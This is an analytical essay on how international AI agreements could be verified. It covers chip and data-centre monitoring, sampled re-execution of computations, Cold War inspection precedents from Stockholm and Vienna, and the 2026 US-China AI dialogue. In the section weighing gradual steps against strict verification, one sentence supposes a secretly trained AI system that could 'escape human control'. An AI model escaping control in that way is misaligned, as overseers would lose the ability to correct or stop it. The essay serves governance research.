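Inspectors might find it hard to get inside data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a rule covering every data centre above five megawatts would apply to hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run governments' classified networks. More than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. The paper therefore favours tracking and monitoring the chips themselves.

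The agreement allows the chips at declared sites, so only their use can violate it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as feasible today but notes that they need many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can learn little about a run that ended the day before they arrived.

### Watching the chips

Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor declared sites continuously. Besides the cameras, power readings and limits on connections described earlier, their draft allows for mechanisms in the chips, including some that would let the council switch chips off remotely. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already receives data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors at nuclear sites. But they think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. They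 cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. Until then, chips in use would need inspectors on site.

The INF Treaty shows what resident inspectors can do with limited access. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, which, according to The Moscow Times (2012), had made the banned SS-20 and also the similar but permitted SS-25. They had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. They watched the plant's perimeter and gate but did not go inside. The treaty let them weigh and in some cases x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

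A data centre can likewise do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. But a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail before anyone can use it, whereas a trained model can run where it is or be sent out over a network. Scher and colleagues think that power use, heat and network traffic, measured from outside, would give some clues but not enough assurance. Resident inspectors at a data centre would need more access than the Americans had at Votkinsk.

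More access would expose more secrets, including model parameters, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. The draft requires challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but whatever reached the technical body would still go to Washington and Beijing. Protecting secrets therefore requires limiting what inspectors and their instruments record.

Inspectors could check declared computations by having parts of them repeated. An operator would keep a complete record of what its chips did and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. Inspectors would then pick short stretches of the record at random. A computer that both governments had examined would stay in the building, repeat those stretches, and report only whether the results matched and whether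 the work was of a permitted kind. Sampling is far more effective here than in site visits because each check takes few resources. If an operator had falsified 10% of the record, 30 random checks would catch it about 96% of the time.

The method works only if the record covers every chip in the building, repeated calculations give results close enough to compare, and both governments trust the checking computer. Scher and colleagues describe research on AI verification as early-stage, and no arms agreement has yet relied on such a system.

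Their draft also makes a concession much like Stockholm's paragraph 74. At sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, foreign inspectors might get less physical access, with automated checks in their place. Stockholm could safely exempt defence installations because nobody can assemble an invasion force inside one building, but a forbidden training run would fit in a single classified data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational cheater will exploit that part. Unless the automated checks are as good as the inspectors they replace, a government planning a secret run would put it in a facility it had declared sensitive.

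## Whether the measures built trust, and what AI proposals take from them

Lundin calls the acceptance of inspection a "breakthrough in principle". He does not think the main value of inspections was protection against surprise attack, which three inspections a year could not have provided. A government that let foreign officers onto its territory gave the others some reason to believe it would keep the rest of the agreement. He adds that armed forces in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted inspection.

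### Which came first

Perhaps the measures produced trust. Or perhaps Gorbachev had already decided to end the confrontation, and the Stockholm Document only recorded his decision.

The order of events favours the second explanation, since NATO got inspection only after the leadership in Moscow had changed. So does the decade before Stockholm, when relations got worse even though the Helsinki measures had been in force since 1975. Lundin also notes that states carried out much of the disarmament after the Cold War unilaterally. He thinks chance played a large part, since several old Soviet leaders died in quick succession and a much younger one took over. As he remembers them, many of the negotiators were trying to limit damage, because they thought the talks politically necessary but did not want to give up any freedom of action. He advises "extreme caution" about causes, and concedes that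 few observers give the negotiations much weight.

Even so, he thinks the measures arguably helped prepare the way for later disarmament. His evidence is what he saw as an observer at exercises in West Germany from 1987. Some of the Soviet and East German officers there had never visited a Western country or met Western soldiers. He recalls an East German colonel asking a soldier on a West German tank where he came from. The soldier answered "Drüben" ("over there"), meaning East Germany, and nobody spoke. He was recalling an agreement he had worked on himself, and his account is evidence of contact between officers, not of a change in any government's policy.

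The two explanations are compatible if accepting inspection worked as a signal. Suppose that a Western analyst in 1986 gave a 30% chance that the new Soviet leaders sincerely wanted peace. Sincere leaders would accept inspectors with a probability of 90%. Aggressive ones would accept with a probability of only 30%, because inspectors might expose their plans. Bayes' rule then gives

P(sincere | accept) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

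If the leaders refused inspection, the analyst's estimate of the chance that they were sincere would fall from 30% to about 6%. A promise not to attack would leave the estimate at 30%, because an aggressive government can make that promise as easily as a sincere one. These figures are invented, but they show why NATO preferred inspection to declarations. Marshal Ogarkov's map of Soviet exercises suggests that openness had real disadvantages for Moscow. The thaw probably came first, and inspection let other governments see that it was genuine.

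### The Vienna Documents and Ukraine

The same states adopted a successor, the Vienna Document, in November 1990. It kept the Stockholm measures and added a yearly exchange of information on each state's peacetime forces, with visits to check the information. NATO had tried and failed to get this in 1986. The new document also let a state worried by unusual military activity ask for an explanation. The other state had 48 hours to reply, and the first could then call a meeting. Governments revised the text in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 1992 version cut the threshold for announcing an exercise from 13,000 troops to 9,000.

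The regime faced its first major test in a war between two of its members in 2014. On 26 February, the day before soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, President Putin ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The rules still exempted alert exercises from advance notice, an exemption NATO had wanted in the 1980s.

Ukraine then invited other governments to send military visitors, using a clause meant to dispel concerns about military activities. However, its opponents controlled the places that most needed inspecting. Thirty states sent 56 unarmed people in March. Armed men repeatedly stopped them from entering Crimea and once fired warning shots. In April separatists in the eastern town of Sloviansk seized a German-led team that was in the country on a Vienna Document visit, and held most of its members for eight days.

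On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border and in Crimea. Russia did not answer in time and stayed away from the meetings that followed. At the meeting on 18 February, American ambassador Michael Carpenter told the other governments that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 at the end of January. Russia invaded six days later. It stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of data in 2023, so other governments now learn little through the regime about the army that worries them most.

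Lack of legal force is probably not why the Vienna Document failed, since a legally binding treaty fared no better. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and in November 2023 it withdrew.

### What a refusal tells the others

A regime without penalties can still make a refusal visible. Without an agreed procedure, Moscow could have dismissed Ukraine's question as interference. Because Russia had accepted the procedure, it broke its own commitment when it failed to answer by a known deadline, and more than 50 governments could see that it had. In the calculation above, a refusal divides the odds of sincerity by seven, while an acceptance only triples them, because sincere governments nearly always accept. Refusal is strong evidence only if governments routinely answer. If half of all requests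 went unanswered for innocent reasons, another unanswered request would be little evidence of insincerity.

Other governments must also be willing to conclude that an attack is likely. By February 2022 commercial satellites had photographed the Russian camps and the United States had published its warnings, yet French military intelligence still thought an invasion unlikely. Sceptics could explain away Russia's silence along with the other evidence. Lundin had conceded in 2019 that measures of this kind generally cannot prevent war or even surprise attack.

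### Borrowing from Vienna for military AI

The closest borrowing is in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025), which draws on the 2011 text rather than the Stockholm Document. Miotto works at the conflict prevention centre of the OSCE, which succeeded the CSCE and runs the Vienna Document regime. He thinks governments are unlikely to amend the document while the war in Ukraine is damaging relations, so he proposes that they, and states outside the OSCE region, draw on it for voluntary measures instead.

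Miotto doubts that governments will let anyone inspect military AI software. A state that admitted its system's errors and biases would be telling an adversary where it was weak. Inspectors would also lack reliable methods, since researchers do not agree on how to test whether such a system behaves as its designers intended. He would therefore start with military doctrine, budgets, research plans and visible equipment, which the Vienna Document already covers.

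His example is a state that sends a reconnaissance drone navigated by AI to patrol its border. The neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it means a change in military posture. The state could address those concerns with notices and explanations, without anyone inspecting the software.

This is sensible for drones and tanks, but an army can change what a drone does by updating its software, without any visible change. Miotto also limits his paper to narrow AI in the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document covers, which leaves out warships and nuclear command systems. He makes no proposals for limiting the training of general-purpose models.

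He also says that governments need some trust in each other before they can negotiate such measures effectively. His own evidence counts against this. OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security between 2013 and 2016. The organisation decides by consensus, so Russia and Ukraine both agreed to some of them after Russia seized Crimea. Hostile governments can evidently agree on measures as mild as these, which were mostly exchanges of information about doctrine and policy and the voluntary reporting of software vulnerabilities.

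In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas mentions the 1986 Stockholm Document and the 1990 Vienna Document as history, alongside the Soviet-American hotline of 1963 and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. She does not present the Stockholm text as a template. She argues that confidence-building measures depend on the situation and that the states concerned must work out the procedures together. Her study gives governments a list of possible AI measures to react to, which she tested with a group of governments in a workshop and a survey.

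Puscas found growing support for confidence-building measures on AI but no advanced multilateral discussion of what they would be. She sees agreeing on terminology as one early use for them. In 2013, the OSCE's members decided to exchange lists of their national cyber terms because they feared misunderstandings, and they set a common glossary as a longer-term goal.

### The American and Chinese talks

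The United States and China could benefit from such a glossary. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on a technology that Beijing calls AI and the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence".

Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The visit ended on 25 September, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. This was out of date within a day, when Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements,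 which agree on both points.

Neither government has published rules for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, a government that stays silent about an accident can always claim it was too small to report. The Stockholm negotiators argued over troop numbers until the last weekend because it is much easier to show that a state broke a rule about 13,000 troops than one about "large" exercises.

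Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, described somewhat larger aims on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

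Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for AI to remain always under human control but does not mention military operations. The report also does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, which the governments had promised for November. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

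The Shenzhen understanding is what negotiators in 1984 would have called a declaration, rather than a practical measure. Other governments cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking, just as NATO could not verify a Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The incident channel is a practical measure, but its closest precedent is the 1963 hotline, not the Stockholm Document.

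Rivalry continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues against judging AI arrangements between the United States and China as arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged and include no verification or enforcement. She assesses them as confidence-building measures, which she defines as voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. She draws on the general Cold War record of the United States and the Soviet Union and does not single out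 a CSCE document. Her definition fits the weaker Helsinki measures but not those agreed at Stockholm, which were politically binding and open to inspection.

She suggests that the two governments might want even this much because, while both seek military advantage from AI, both fear that it could contribute to a nuclear war by accident or miscalculation. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

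The Safe AI Forum published a more ambitious study by twelve researchers on 24 November. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could check each other's promises about the most advanced models. The first task is to turn general aims into claims that somebody can check. "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" could be such a claim, but "our models are safe" is not. They then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest a division like the one between inspectors, cryptographic records of a computation, and monitoring of chips and data centres. Their abstract refers to "lessons from past cooperation" but names neither the Stockholm Document nor its successors. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that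 finding acceptable ones will take more research and testing, some of which they would like done in ways both countries trust.

### Modest steps or strict verification

Before the American and Chinese talks began, governments were already arguing about whether confidence-building measures or a binding treaty should come first. Puscas records that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insisted that such measures must not become a substitute for a treaty. Turkey wanted a step-by-step approach that gave the measures priority. Britain argued that a treaty would not reduce risk enough on its own, and that states would need confidence-building measures to implement one anyway.

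One argument for modest steps is that nothing else is available. The tools for verifying what a data centre computes are still immature, and no government has agreed to admit foreign inspectors to its leading AI companies. Governments can, however, open an incident channel now. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests beginning with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks and biological weapons. Neither government gains if a terrorist group succeeds, so neither has much reason to cheat. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise argues that the talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

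This camp can draw a second argument from the history of the CSCE. The Helsinki measures failed, but after the dispute over ZAPAD-81, NATO governments knew they needed to ask for a larger zone and a right to inspect. Governments might find the gaps in a weak AI agreement in the same way, and the officials who ran it would at least know whom to contact.

The case for strict verification from the start rests on the damage a single breach could do. A state that hid a military exercise in 1987 would usually have deprived its neighbours of some information but left them their armies, whereas a state that secretly trained an AI system powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals or escape human control might leave the others no chance to respond. Small risks also add up over time. If the chance of a successful secret violation is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about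 33%. Catching most cheating would have been excellent for military exercises but could be too little for AI. A regime that did only that might even do harm, if honest governments slowed down because they believed that everyone else had.

The gradualists' other difficulty is time. Eleven years passed between Helsinki and Stockholm. MIRI's drafters use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for eleven years, the total reduction would be a factor of about 177,000. A training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need less than 10¹⁹, far below anything inspectors could find. Slow talks can also suit a government that wants no result, as they suited Moscow early in the Stockholm conference.

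The two camps disagree less once they specify which commitment they mean. A missed alert through an incident channel would be unfortunate but tolerable, and requiring inspectors before opening the channel would only delay something useful. Inspection matters more for a ban on dangerous training, because a state that complies gives up capabilities that a cheating state could use against it. Even MIRI's drafters, who want the strictest regime, outline an early stage in which the United States and China only notify each other of large training runs.

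The gradualists still have to explain what would make governments move from alerts to inspections. At Madrid in 1983, the CSCE states required that any measures agreed at their next conference be verifiable, so they had accepted verification before the talks began. The statements that founded the dialogue between the United States and China commit the two governments only to exchanging views.
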